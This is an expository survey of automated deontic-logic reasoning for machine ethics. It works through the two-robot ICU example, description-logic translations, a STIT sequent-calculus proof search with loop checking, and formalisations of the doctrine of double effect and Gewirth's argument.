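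Both norms in this example depend on what the car believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni add operators for belief because "if you believe there is a cyclist" and "if you cannot rule out a cyclist" lead to different decisions when the car does not know whether a cyclist is there. A care robot could use the second form to withhold a dose when it cannot rule out that the patient has refused. The translation to MaxSAT works when the conditions of all norms concern the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs determine which norms exist. It finds the best decision given what the agent believes, but that decision is guaranteed to be the best in fact only if the beliefs are true. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that satisfiability for the full logic with beliefs is PSPACE-complete, and they have not yet tested the method on realistic problems.

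A designer who uses this logic can't express a duty that leaves a choice open, such as "the robot must treat the patient or fetch someone who can". Requiring one specific action demands too much, since the other would also fulfil the duty. The designer could introduce a new letter for "the patient gets help" and define it as true when the robot does either action, but would have to anticipate every such case.

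The weights have their own drawback, because they allow small violations to add up. If ten minor norms have weight 1 each, a ban on killing needs a weight of at least 11 to outweigh them all. A designer who wants the ban to be absolute can make it a hard constraint instead. But if two hard constraints conflict, the solver can report only that there is no solution.

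## Two decision procedures for obligations, worked through

A decision procedure can be impractical, for example if it searches every model up to some enormous size. Researchers have developed more usable procedures for standard deontic logic and deontic STIT. The procedure for standard deontic logic uses an existing theorem prover, and its designers tried it on a hypothetical hospital with two robots.

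### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The hospital example comes from Bringsjord and colleagues, who used it to illustrate their "provably permissible" rule. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient who is on life support but should gradually come off it as she recovers. Robot 2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug.

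Each robot can do one terrible thing. Robot 1 can end its patient's life support without authorisation (*term*) to give her organs to five people who would otherwise soon die. Robot 2 can delay the pain medication to save the hospital money (*delay*).

The example uses John Horty's deontic STIT logic. $[1]p$ means that robot 1 sees to it that $p$, and $\otimes_1 p$ means that robot 1 ought to see to it that $p$. The overseers can choose among four ethical codes, two harsh and two kind. (Bringsjord and colleagues write O and O* for $K$ and $K^*$.)

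| Code | Formulas | In words |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | $J \to \otimes_1 \textit{term}$ | Robot 1 ought to end life support. |
| $J^*$ | $J^* \to J$ and $J^* \to \otimes_2 \textit{delay}$ | The same, and robot 2 ought to delay the drug. |
| $K$ | $K \to \otimes_2 \neg\textit{delay}$ | Robot 2 ought not to delay the drug. |
| $K^*$ | $K^* \to K$ and $K^* \to \otimes_1 \neg\textit{term}$ | The same, and robot 1 ought not to end life support. |

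The robots' actions can lead to four outcomes. Bringsjord and colleagues ranked them with plus signs, minus signs and exclamation marks, because numbers might have led readers to think that the method assumes utilitarianism.

| Robot 1 ends life support? | Robot 2 delays the drug? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | $+!!$ (best) |
| no | yes | $-$ |
| yes | no | $-!$ |
| yes | yes | $-!!$ (worst) |

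A utilitarian could dispute this ranking, which ignores the five people waiting for organs. The logic takes it as given. The first row, for example, becomes

$$([1]\neg\textit{term} \land [2]\neg\textit{delay}) \to \textit{best}$$

The overseers want to know which code guarantees the best outcome. The formulas in the two tables aren't enough to determine this, because they specify duties and consequences but don't ensure that the robots do their duty. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore add the assumption $\otimes_i \otimes_i p \to [i]p$, which means that a robot fulfills what they call its stringent obligations, where it ought to see to it that it ought to see to something. In the models that Lyon and van Berkel use for this logic, an agent's ideal worlds do not depend on which world it is in, so $\otimes_i p$ always implies $\otimes_i \otimes_i p$. In these models, the assumption therefore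 makes the robots fulfill every obligation.

Given this assumption, only $K^*$ guarantees the best outcome. $J$ and $J^*$ require robot 1 to kill its patient. $K$ requires robot 2 to deliver the drug but leaves robot 1 free to kill its patient or not.

Anyone can see this by inspection, but a real code might have thousands of norms and need a program to check them. Bringsjord and colleagues explain how to give the problem to an ordinary first-order prover. They turn the operators into functions, so that "robot 1 ought not to end life support" becomes the term `o(r1,n(term))`, and use a predicate $T$ to mark such terms as theorems. A complete first-order prover will eventually confirm the guarantee for $K^*$. For the other three codes it may search forever, even though Horty's logic is decidable, because the translation doesn't include a stopping condition.

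### The hospital in standard deontic logic

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, avoided this problem by moving the example to standard deontic logic and using a prover that always stops on the translated formulas. They replaced $\otimes_1$ and $\otimes_2$ with the single operator $O$ and moved the agent into the name of the action. "Robot 1 ought to end life support" becomes $O\,\textit{term}$, where *term* now means that robot 1 ends it. The code $K^*$, for example, becomes

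$$K^* \to K \qquad\qquad K^* \to O\neg\textit{term} \qquad\qquad K \to O\neg\textit{delay}$$

The rules about outcomes have to hold in the ideal alternatives as well as in the actual world, so each appears twice, once as it stands and once inside $O$. Let $N$ be all of these formulas together. To find out whether $K^*$ guarantees the best outcome, the prover tests whether

$$N \land K^* \land P\neg\textit{best}$$

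is satisfiable. The last part states that some ideal alternative lacks the best outcome. If the formula has no model, there can be no such alternative.

It has no model. In every ideal alternative, $K^*$ rules out ending life support, and $K$, which follows from $K^*$, rules out delaying the drug. The outcome rule then makes the outcome the best one.

The corresponding formula for $K$ does have a model. In one such model, robot 1 ends life support in the only ideal alternative, while robot 2 delivers the drug, which satisfies $K$ and gives the outcome $-!$. The formulas for $J$ and $J^*$ are also satisfiable, so only $K^*$ passes, as Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) state in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*.

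The test proves $O\,\textit{best}$, that the best outcome ought to come about. The two papers describe the result more strongly, as showing that the best outcome will come about if $K^*$ is in force. But the formula concerns only ideal alternatives, and nothing in $N$ stops both robots from misbehaving in the actual world. To prove that the best outcome will come about, one must also assume that the robots obey, for example $O\neg\textit{term} \to \neg\textit{term}$ and $O\neg\textit{delay} \to \neg\textit{delay}$.

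The move to standard deontic logic also loses the information about whose duty is whose, which a hospital will want if the patient in pain doesn't get her drug and it has to find out which robot failed. Furbach and colleagues justify the move by noting that Horty's logic is reportedly not essentially different, and the choice of logic doesn't affect which code wins in this example. But the duty in $O\,\textit{best}$ isn't assigned to a particular robot. In STIT, neither robot ought to see to the best outcome, because neither can bring it about alone.

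### Translating obligations into a description logic

Furbach and colleagues translated the formulas of standard deontic logic into ALC instead of writing a prover for them. ALC is one of the description logics, which computer scientists developed for defining concepts. In ALC, "a patient who takes only painkillers" is $\textit{Patient} \sqcap \forall \textit{takes}.\textit{Painkiller}$, where $\sqcap$ means "and" and $\forall \textit{takes}.\textit{Painkiller}$ means that everything the patient takes is a painkiller.

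An obligatory formula is true in all ideal alternatives, just as "painkiller" is true of all the patient's drugs. The translation therefore treats each world as an individual, each letter as a concept, and "is an ideal alternative of" as a relation $r$.

| Standard deontic logic | ALC |
|---|---|
| $Op$ | $\forall r.p$ |
| $Pp$ | $\exists r.p$ |
| $p \land q$ | $p \sqcap q$ |
| $p \lor q$ | $p \sqcup q$ |
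| $K \to O\neg\textit{delay}$ | $\neg K \sqcup \forall r.\neg\textit{delay}$ |
| every world has an ideal alternative | $\top \sqsubseteq \exists r.\top$ |

In the last row, $\top$ is true of everything and $\sqsubseteq$ means "is included in". A description logic separates general axioms such as this one from facts about particular individuals. Furbach and colleagues also tried putting the codes and the outcome rules among the general axioms. The codes and rules then hold in every world, including the ideal alternatives of ideal alternatives, so they don't need a second copy inside $O$.

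A further step, which takes polynomial time, turns the axioms into if-then clauses for a theorem prover called Hyper. These are the clauses that matter for $K^*$, with $\bot$ for a contradiction:

- $K^*(x) \to K(x)$
- $K^*(x) \land r(x,y) \land \textit{term}(y) \to \bot$
- $K(x) \land r(x,y) \land \textit{delay}(y) \to \bot$
- $\textit{term}(x) \lor \textit{delay}(x) \lor \textit{best}(x)$

The last clause is the rule for the best outcome, rewritten with "or". To test $K^*$, the prover starts with a world $a$ where $K^*$ is true and some ideal alternative lacks the best outcome. The search then runs as follows.

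1. Add a world $b$ with $r(a,b)$ and $\neg\textit{best}(b)$.
2. Derive $K(a)$ from $K^*(a)$.
3. Apply the last clause to $b$, which splits the search into three branches.
4. Close the branch with $\textit{term}(b)$, which $K^*$ forbids.
5. Close the branch with $\textit{delay}(b)$, which $K$ forbids.
6. Close the branch with $\textit{best}(b)$, which contradicts step 1.

No branch remains open, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If the search starts with $K(a)$ instead, the branch containing $\textit{term}(b)$ stays open and describes a counter-model.

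The axiom that every world has an ideal alternative still requires an alternative for $b$, another for that alternative, and so on, so a prover that always added a new world would never finish. Hyper does stop, because it is a decision procedure for SHIQ, a description logic that includes ALC.

Hyper took 0.048 seconds to show that the formula for $K^*$ is unsatisfiable, or 2.596 seconds including the translation into clauses. Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.548 seconds. The example is tiny, so these times give little idea of how long a full hospital code would take.

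### Checking that the code is consistent

If the overseers put $J$ and $K^*$ in force together, robot 1 ought both to end life support and not to end it. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction, so the formula for the best outcome is again unsatisfiable, and the test reports that this outcome is guaranteed. It would report the same of the worst outcome. Overseers therefore need to check that the code is satisfiable before they rely on any guarantee.

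Furbach and colleagues use the same prover for this and try it on a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm posed in 1963. A man ought not to steal ($s$), but he does. If he steals, he ought to be punished ($p$). If he doesn't steal, he ought not to be punished. They compare three ways of writing these statements down.

| Statement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought not to steal. | $O\neg s$ | $O\neg s$ | $O\neg s$ |
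| He steals. | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| If he steals, he ought to be punished. | $s \to Op$ | $O(s \to p)$ | $s \to Op$ |
| If he does not, he ought not to be punished. | $O(\neg s \to \neg p)$ | $O(\neg s \to \neg p)$ | $\neg s \to O\neg p$ |

Version 1 is inconsistent. He steals, so he ought to be punished. But in every ideal alternative he does not steal and so is not punished, which means he also ought not to be punished. Hyper found the inconsistency in 0.03 seconds, not counting translation.

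Version 2 is consistent, but its third line is redundant. Since he steals in no ideal alternative, $O(s \to p)$ is true whatever $p$ means, and "if he steals, he ought to get a medal" would also be true. The prover detects such redundancy by replacing a line with its negation and testing whether the result is unsatisfiable. Version 2 also does not imply that this thief ought to be punished.

Furbach and colleagues prefer version 3, which does imply it. But because $O\neg s$ and $Op$ are now both true, in every ideal alternative the man does not steal but is still punished for stealing. No prover can repair this, because the problem comes from treating every duty as a description of the same ideal worlds. Bringsjord and colleagues give a hospital version of the puzzle, in which a surgeon fails to perform a life-saving operation.

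### Checking a proof and finding one

A hospital that needs to know which robot ought to do what has to stay with STIT. In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded natural deduction for Horty's deontic STIT in Athena, so that Athena could check proofs about what agents ought to do. They suggested that these proofs, translated into English, could also explain a robot's reasons.

Lyon and van Berkel point out that the system had no method for constructing explicit proofs, no guarantee of termination, and no explanation of failed searches. A proof checker is enough when a person supplies the proof, but a robot on a night ward has to find its own, and people will want to know why a search failed.

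Natural deduction makes the search difficult. Suppose a program has to prove $q$ by modus ponens, the rule that derives $q$ from $p$ and $p \to q$. The rule doesn't specify which $p$ to use, and there are infinitely many candidates. Lyon and van Berkel instead use a sequent calculus, a kind of proof system that the logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. In their version, a program only needs to consider formulas that are part of the one it has to prove.

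### Searching for a proof by trying to refute the formula

A model of deontic STIT consists of the worlds that are possible at one moment. Each agent's choices divide these worlds into groups, and for each agent at least one whole group is ideal. Agents are independent, so any combination of one choice per agent must have at least one world in common.

A labelled sequent records facts about such a model. The labels $w$, $u$ and $z$ stand for worlds. In

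$$R_{[i]}zu,\; I_{\otimes_i}z \;\Rightarrow\; z{:}\,[i]p,\; u{:}\,p$$

the left side states that $z$ and $u$ lie in the same choice of agent $i$ and that $z$ is ideal for $i$. The whole sequent means that if the left side holds, at least one formula on the right is true at its world. A counter-model therefore has to satisfy everything on the left and make everything on the right false.

To test a formula $\varphi$, the program starts with $\Rightarrow w{:}\,\varphi$ and applies the rules of the calculus backwards, from conclusion to premises. Each step derives what else must hold if $\varphi$ is false at $w$. In the table, $\langle i \rangle p$ means that $i$'s choice leaves $p$ possible, and $\ominus_i p$ means that $i$ is permitted to see to it that $p$.

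| Formula that must be false at $w$ | What the program does |
|---|---|
| $p \lor q$ | makes both $p$ and $q$ false at $w$ |
| $p \land q$ | splits the search, with $p$ false in one branch and $q$ false in the other |
| $\Box p$ | adds a world where $p$ is false |
| $\Diamond p$ | makes $p$ false at every world |
| $[i]p$ | adds a world in the same choice of $i$ where $p$ is false |
| $\langle i \rangle p$ | makes $p$ false at every world in the same choice of $i$ |
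| $\otimes_i p$ | adds a world that is ideal for $i$ where $p$ is false |
| $\ominus_i p$ | makes $p$ false at every world that is ideal for $i$ |

Other rules enforce the model's structure. For example, if one world is ideal for an agent, every world in the same choice must be ideal too. A branch closes when $p$ and $\neg p$ would both have to be false at the same world.

The principle that an agent who ought to see to something can see to it, $\otimes_i p \to \Diamond[i]p$, shows how a search succeeds.

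1. Suppose the principle is false at $w$. Then $\otimes_i p$ is true and $\Diamond[i]p$ is false.
2. Agent $i$ needs an ideal world, so add $z$.
3. Since $\Diamond[i]p$ is false, $[i]p$ is false at $z$. Add a world $u$ in the same choice where $p$ is false.
4. The world $u$ shares a choice with an ideal world, so it is ideal too.
5. Since $\otimes_i p$ is true, $p$ is true at $u$, which contradicts step 3.

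The only branch has closed, so the principle is valid. The record of the search, read backward from the contradiction to the starting sequent, is a formal proof.

### How the search can run forever

Several rules add worlds, and each new world can require another. Lyon and van Berkel demonstrate this with two agents who have at most two choices each, and the formula $\Diamond[1]p \lor \Diamond[2]q$, which means that agent 1 can see to it that $p$ or agent 2 can see to it that $q$. A single world where $p$ and $q$ are both false is enough to refute the formula, but a program that only applies the rules keeps adding worlds and never reaches an answer.

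For the formula to be false, $[1]p$ and $[2]q$ must be false at every world. One line of the search goes like this.

1. $[1]p$ is false at $w$, so add $u_1$ in the same choice of agent 1, with $p$ false.
2. $[2]q$ is false at $u_1$, so add $u_2$ in the same choice of agent 2, with $q$ false.
3. $[1]p$ is false at $u_2$, so add $u_3$ in the same choice of agent 1, with $p$ false.
4. $[2]q$ is false at $u_3$, so add $u_4$, and so on without end.

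The program could have stopped by making $q$ false at $u_1$, but the rules require a new world instead. Limiting each agent to two choices does not make it stop, because the program can satisfy the limit by putting older worlds into the same choice, and the newest world still needs a successor.

In 2020 Sara Negri and Edi Pavlović published a similar proof search for STIT without obligations, meant to show that the logic is decidable. Lyon and van Berkel argue that the search can run forever on this same formula. Since the logic is decidable, the fault is only in the search. Lyon and van Berkel conjecture that a modified version of their own loop check would fix it.

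### The loop check

The program keeps a family tree of the worlds it adds, with $w$ at the root. Whenever a world has exactly the same false formulas as a non-root ancestor and is ideal for the same agents, the program marks it as blocked and adds no descendants to it.

In the example, $p$, $[1]p$ and $[2]q$ must be false at both $u_1$ and $u_3$, so $u_3$ is blocked and the program never adds $u_4$. In the finished counter-model, $u_1$ takes the place of $u_3$. Agent 1's choice at $u_2$ had to include another world where $p$ is false, and $u_1$ can be that world.

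This guarantees that every line of descent ends. Suppose $\varphi$ has $m$ subformulas and there are $n$ agents. For each world, the program records which subformulas must be false and for which agents the world is ideal, so there are at most $2^{m+n}$ different records. A line of descent with more worlds than this must repeat a record. For $\Diamond[1]p \lor \Diamond[2]q$, which has seven subformulas and two agents, the limit is $2^9 = 512$, though the search already repeats a record at $u_3$. Each world also has a limited number of children, so the whole tree is finite.

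The independence of agents could still cause an endless search. For each way of picking one world per agent, the program may have to add a world where the corresponding choices meet, and this meeting world can then be picked in further combinations. Because it lies in choices that already exist, picking it produces no new combination of choices, so the program never uses a meeting world to create another one. If a meeting world requires another world in the same choice of some agent, the program attaches that world to the older world from which the choice came.

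The search must stop because there are finitely many worlds and formulas, and every step must add something new. It can still become very large. Ten worlds and three agents give 1,000 ways to pick one world per agent, and each may require a new world.

### Reading a counter-model off a failed search

If no rule can add anything to a branch and the branch has not closed, the formula is invalid, and the program builds a counter-model from the last sequent:

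- The worlds are the labels that are not blocked.
- Two worlds share a choice of an agent if the left side links them. A link to a blocked world goes to the matching ancestor instead.
- The ideal worlds are those marked as ideal on the left side.
- A letter $p$ is true at a world exactly when $\neg p$ is among the formulas that must be false there.

Lyon and van Berkel prove that this always gives a model of the logic, and that every formula on the right side is false at its own world in that model. The starting formula $\varphi$ is one of these, so the model refutes it.

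### Three questions about Yara's promise

Lyon and van Berkel apply the procedure to three tasks. Let $\Sigma$ be an agent's obligations and the relevant facts, joined by "and".

| Task | Question | Formula to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty checking | Does the agent have this duty? | $\Sigma \to \otimes_i p$ | yes if valid |
| Compliance checking | Does a planned choice comply with the agent's duties? | $\Sigma \to \otimes_i \neg p$ | yes if not valid |
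| Joint fulfilment checking | Can the agent fulfil all its duties together? | $\Sigma \to \bot$ | yes if not valid |

As an example of duty checking, suppose Yara has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon. Let $n$ mean that she arrives before noon and $f$ that she walks. She ought to arrive before noon ($\otimes_y n$), but she could choose not to ($\Diamond[y]\neg n$). She could choose to walk ($\Diamond[y]f$), and walking would get her there in time ($\Box(f \to n)$). To check whether she is obliged to walk, the program starts with these four formulas true and $\otimes_y f$ false at $w$.

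1. Since $\otimes_y f$ is false, add an ideal world $z$ where she does not walk.
2. Since $\otimes_y n$ is true, she arrives before noon at $z$.
3. Since she could choose not to arrive in time, add a world $u$ where she is late.
4. Since she could choose to walk, add a world $v$ where she walks.
5. Since walking gets her there in time, she arrives in time at $v$ and does not walk at $u$.

Nothing contradicts anything else, so the search ends with a counter-model of four worlds, each a separate choice for Yara.

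| World | Does she walk? | Is she there before noon? | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | no | either | no |
| $u$ | no | no | no |
| $v$ | yes | yes | no |
| $z$ | no | yes | yes |

The world $z$ explains the answer, because Yara keeps her promise there without walking. The table gives a counter-model, which shows only that the facts leave a possibility open, and doesn't describe Yara's situation. For example, walking is not ideal in this model, so she is obliged not to walk in it, although nothing in her promise implies that.

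If walking is the only way to arrive in time, the facts include $\Box(n \to f)$, so at $z$ she is either late or walks. Step 2 rules out being late and step 1 rules out walking, so both branches close, and she is obliged to walk.

A plan can be logically consistent with an agent's duties and still violate them, so a compliance check has to test for more than consistency. Jade ought to keep left, for example, but she can ride on the right without logical contradiction. Yara's plan to drive complies, but if she also knew that a closed road would make her late by car, it would follow that she ought not to drive. The program's answer therefore depends on whether somebody supplied that fact. Compliance also means only that driving is permissible, not that it is a good idea.

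Yara's duties conflict when she also promises Lisa to collect a package ($p$) from a post office that closes at noon. She cannot both collect the package and arrive before noon ($n$), so $\Box([y]p \to \neg[y]n)$. The program adds an ideal world for Yara. All worlds in the same choice are also ideal, and both duties apply to them, so by that choice she sees to it that she arrives before noon and that the package is collected. This contradicts the formula, so the program has proved that she cannot fulfil all her duties.

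The check does not tell her which promise to break. Because her duties and the facts contradict each other, duty checking would now classify anything as her duty. A robot therefore has to run this check before the other two. If it finds a conflict, the robot's designers need a way to rank duties, which this logic lacks. The logic also has no conditional obligations for cases like the thief's, which Lyon and van Berkel leave to future work.

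### Speed and readability

Lyon and van Berkel recommend their method for its transparency rather than for real-time decisions. Their 2024 paper gives the algorithm in pseudocode and leaves writing and testing a theorem prover for later, so it has no running times to compare with Hyper's. The number of agents will probably affect running time a great deal, because STIT is much harder to decide with two agents than with one. Yara's questions involve one agent, but the hospital has two robots.

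The transparency is also limited. Lyon and van Berkel intend their proofs and counter-models for experts, and note that informal explanations may suit lay people better. Their program doesn't always find the shortest proof, and a proof may include unnecessary premises. For example, if walking is the only way for Yara to arrive in time, her duty to walk follows without the premise that walking gets her there in time. Lyon and van Berkel suggest filtering out such premises. A nurse who wants to know why a robot withheld a drug would still need someone to turn the labelled sequents into plain language.

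## The case for expressive logics that are undecidable

The procedures for standard deontic logic and deontic STIT always stop, but neither logic can express what an agent believes or intends, which many moral judgements depend on. One doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve her pain, knowing it could shorten her life, while another may give the same dose to kill her. The action and the result are the same, but most people would call only the second doctor a murderer.

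Examples like this support an argument against insisting on decidability:

1. Ethical principles speak of what agents believe and intend, of when they do so, of the agent itself, and of all the actions available to it.
2. A logic that can express such principles needs several modal operators and quantifiers.
3. Such logics are in general undecidable.
4. Therefore a machine with a decidable logic reasons from a misstated principle.

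The third premise is the easiest to establish. First-order logic is undecidable, and adding modal operators leaves all of it in place, so the resulting logic is undecidable too. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, call the proof trivial for their own logics. They require an ethical reasoner to be able to tackle problems that no program can solve in general, and they don't regard undecidability as a defect.

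### The doctrine of double effect

The other premises are harder to judge without an example. The usual one is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects, which has a long history in debates about just war. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as five conditions that an action must meet:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
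2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than some fixed amount.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act.

They chose this doctrine partly because experiments have found that people's choices in moral dilemmas tend to follow it, whatever their ethical views.

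The logic needs an operator for intention because of the third condition. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although both did the same thing in the same situation. A table of values can't replace the operator. Most people place a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach.

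The fourth condition separates two well-known cases. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, $P_1$ and $P_2$, who cannot get out of the way. In one case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, $P_3$. In the other, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing $P_3$ in front of it, which will kill $P_3$. Each action kills one person and saves two. Switching complies with the doctrine because the death of $P_3$ is a side effect, but pushing does not because the agent uses $P_3$ to stop the trolley.

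### Double effect in formulas

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a first-order logic with modal operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention, perception, communication and obligation. Each operator takes a time and usually an agent. For example, $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ intends at time $t$ that $\varphi$.

The part of the logic without modal operators is the event calculus, a standard way to describe change. It describes the world by fluents, which are states that can begin and end, such as "$P_3$ is dead". Each action starts some fluents and ends others. Let $\Gamma$ be everything the program knows about the case. The conditions then become:

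| Condition | Formal version |
|---|---|
| 1. Not forbidden | $\Gamma$ does not prove that the agent ought to refrain |
| 2. Enough benefit | $\Gamma$ proves that the net value exceeds $\gamma$ |
| 3. Right intention | $\Gamma$ proves that the agent intends some good effect, and does not prove that it intends a bad one |
| 4. Harm not a means | $\Gamma$ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one |
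| 5. Reluctance | left for future work |

(The formula that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print for the first condition has an extra negation sign, which would reverse its meaning. The table follows their wording.)

For the second condition, let $\mu(f,y)$ be the value of fluent $f$ at moment $y$, let $\alpha_I$ be the fluents that the action starts, and let $\alpha_T$ be those it ends. The program adds up values from the moment after the action to a horizon $H$:

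$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

The program tests whether harm is a means by deleting from $\Gamma$ every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it. Without $P_3$, the switched trolley rolls down an empty side track, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ still survive. In the other case, removing $P_3$ leaves nothing to stop the trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out a flaw in this test. If someone breaks a window with a bat, the blow and the breakage both involve the window, so deleting the window removes the effect along with the cause.

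In the simulations, each death had a value of $-1$ and $\gamma$ was 0.5. The designers supplied the obligation to save $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the program derived the agent's intention from that obligation.

| Step | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in $\Gamma$ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of condition 4 | 0.49 s, passed | 0.055 s, failed |

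Checking conditions 1 and 3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, so all the steps took a little over four seconds.

The choice of horizon can change the verdict. The trolley moves one position per moment, so it kills $P_3$ at moment 3 if the agent pushes. Otherwise it kills $P_1$ at moment 4 and $P_2$ at moment 5. Suppose the program counts prevented deaths as gains. With a horizon of 5, $P_3$ is dead for three moments, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ would have been dead for a combined three moments, so the push gains nothing and fails condition 2. With a horizon of 6, $P_3$ is dead for four moments, compared with a combined five for $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the push passes that condition.

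Undecidability matters most for conditions 1 and 3, which require that something has no proof. If a machine searches for two seconds, finds no proof of a bad intention and counts the condition as met, it is following the permissive rule and could allow a forbidden action because its search was too slow. These conditions are easy to write in the expressive logic, but because the logic is undecidable, they are impossible to check reliably in general.

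Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect undecidability to cause trouble eventually. They suggest building a library of common proof patterns to speed up the search for proofs. They are cautiously optimistic because people who verify software or formalise physics routinely overcome the same difficulty.

### Which requirement costs decidability

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, work from a version of the doctrine that allows self-sacrifice. In this version, an agent may use harm as a means if it knows that the harm will fall only on itself. They derive four requirements for the logic:

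- It needs several modalities, because the doctrine mentions beliefs, intentions and obligations.
- The modalities need times, because what counts is what the agent intended when it acted.
- It needs a way to express beliefs about oneself. A robot may know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7.
- It needs quantifiers, to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

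Only the last of these makes undecidability hard to avoid. Deontic STIT has separate operators for possibility, choice and obligation, and is still decidable. If there are finitely many moments, a designer can use one operator for "intends at noon" and another for "intends at one o'clock". A belief about oneself can have its own operator too. Quantifiers over an open-ended range of people, actions or times usually cause undecidability, for the reasons Kripke's construction illustrates. But a robot that must choose among six actions can compare them one by one, without a quantifier.

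### How ShadowProver searches

Ordinary first-order provers do not handle modal operators, and treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate leads to false conclusions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. A first-order prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" everywhere, including inside what the detective knows, and so derives a contradiction from three true statements.

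ShadowProver, the prover that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used, avoids this with a technique called shadowing. Before it calls a first-order prover, it replaces each modal formula with a single letter. "The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes $p$, and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" becomes $q$. The premises are now $p$, $\neg q$ and the fact that Moe owns the knife, which are consistent.

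Govindarajulu and colleagues describe the method for a small logic with operators for belief, obligation and goals. To find out whether $\varphi$ follows from $\Gamma$, the program goes through these steps:

1. Replace every modal formula in $\Gamma$ and $\varphi$ with a letter, and pass the result to the first-order prover.
2. If the prover finds a proof, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, add to $\Gamma$ whatever the modal rules yield. For example, an agent that believes it has a duty under some condition, and believes that the condition holds, acquires the goal of doing its duty. Then reason forward in the same way inside each agent's beliefs.
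4. If step 3 added nothing, return "fail" and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The program may never get past step 1. The method assumes a prover that reports failure whenever there is no proof, but no first-order prover can do this for every input. If a call to the prover runs forever, the program never applies the modal rules, so it can miss a conclusion that does follow. Limiting the time for each call, and raising the limit every round, would let the program reach the modal rules, but "fail" might then mean only that the last call was too short.

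Step 3 can also run forever. Suppose a care robot believes that a dose is due on day 1, and that whenever a dose is due on one day, another is due the next. Reasoning forward inside these beliefs gives a dose on day 2, then on day 3, and so on. There is always something new to add, so the program never reaches the point where it reports failure.

Govindarajulu and colleagues specify that the program returns a proof if one exists and "fail" otherwise. No program can do this, because the logic contains first-order logic. They call the algorithm a sketch and leave for future work a proof that it is sound and complete relative to a core set of rules.

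Two years later, Bringsjord and colleagues called it "nonsensical" to ask whether their logics are sound or complete. Those properties relate proofs to models, whereas in their logics inference rules alone define what "believes" or "ought" means. It still makes sense to ask whether ShadowProver finds every proof the rules allow. But in a logic without models, a failed search cannot produce a counter-model like the one that explained why Yara was not obliged to walk. Bringsjord and colleagues mention an alternative semantics built on hypergraphs but do not develop it.

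### A workbench for comparing logics

Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy on higher-order logic, which is more expressive still, mainly so that people can compare ethical theories and the logics behind them. A designer adds a deontic logic to LogiKEy by defining a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values and "obligatory" as a statement about the best worlds. Existing provers can then handle the new logic without changes. Benzmüller and colleagues defend this expressive power by arguing that a propositional version of a legal or ethical text will often oversimplify it.

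An example from data protection shows why someone might want to switch logics. European law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. In the example, a contract also requires a company to keep data it has processed lawfully, but the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. These statements contradict each other in standard deontic logic, as in Chisholm's puzzle about the thief, and from them the provers derived an unrelated obligation to kill Mary. In Åqvist's system E, the model finder Nitpick found a model of all the statements and a counter-model to the obligation to kill Mary.

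The provers searched the second version for a contradiction until they hit their time limit. The timeout alone was inconclusive, but the model from Nitpick showed that the second version was consistent. This combination of tools doesn't always work, however. When a student tried similar experiments with a temporal version of STIT, the model finders gave no response, because that logic needs infinite models and they search only finite ones.

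### Gewirth and Kant in formal logic

The largest case study in LogiKEy concerns the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive a moral principle from the bare fact that people act for purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, checked the argument by computer. Its main steps are:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
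2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. The same reasoning applies to everyone who acts for a purpose, so everyone who does has this right.

Formalising the words "any purpose" calls for higher-order logic, because the formalisation treats purposes as propositions and quantifies over all of them. The word "I" refers to a different person for each speaker, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added contexts of speech to the deontic logic of Carmo and Jones.

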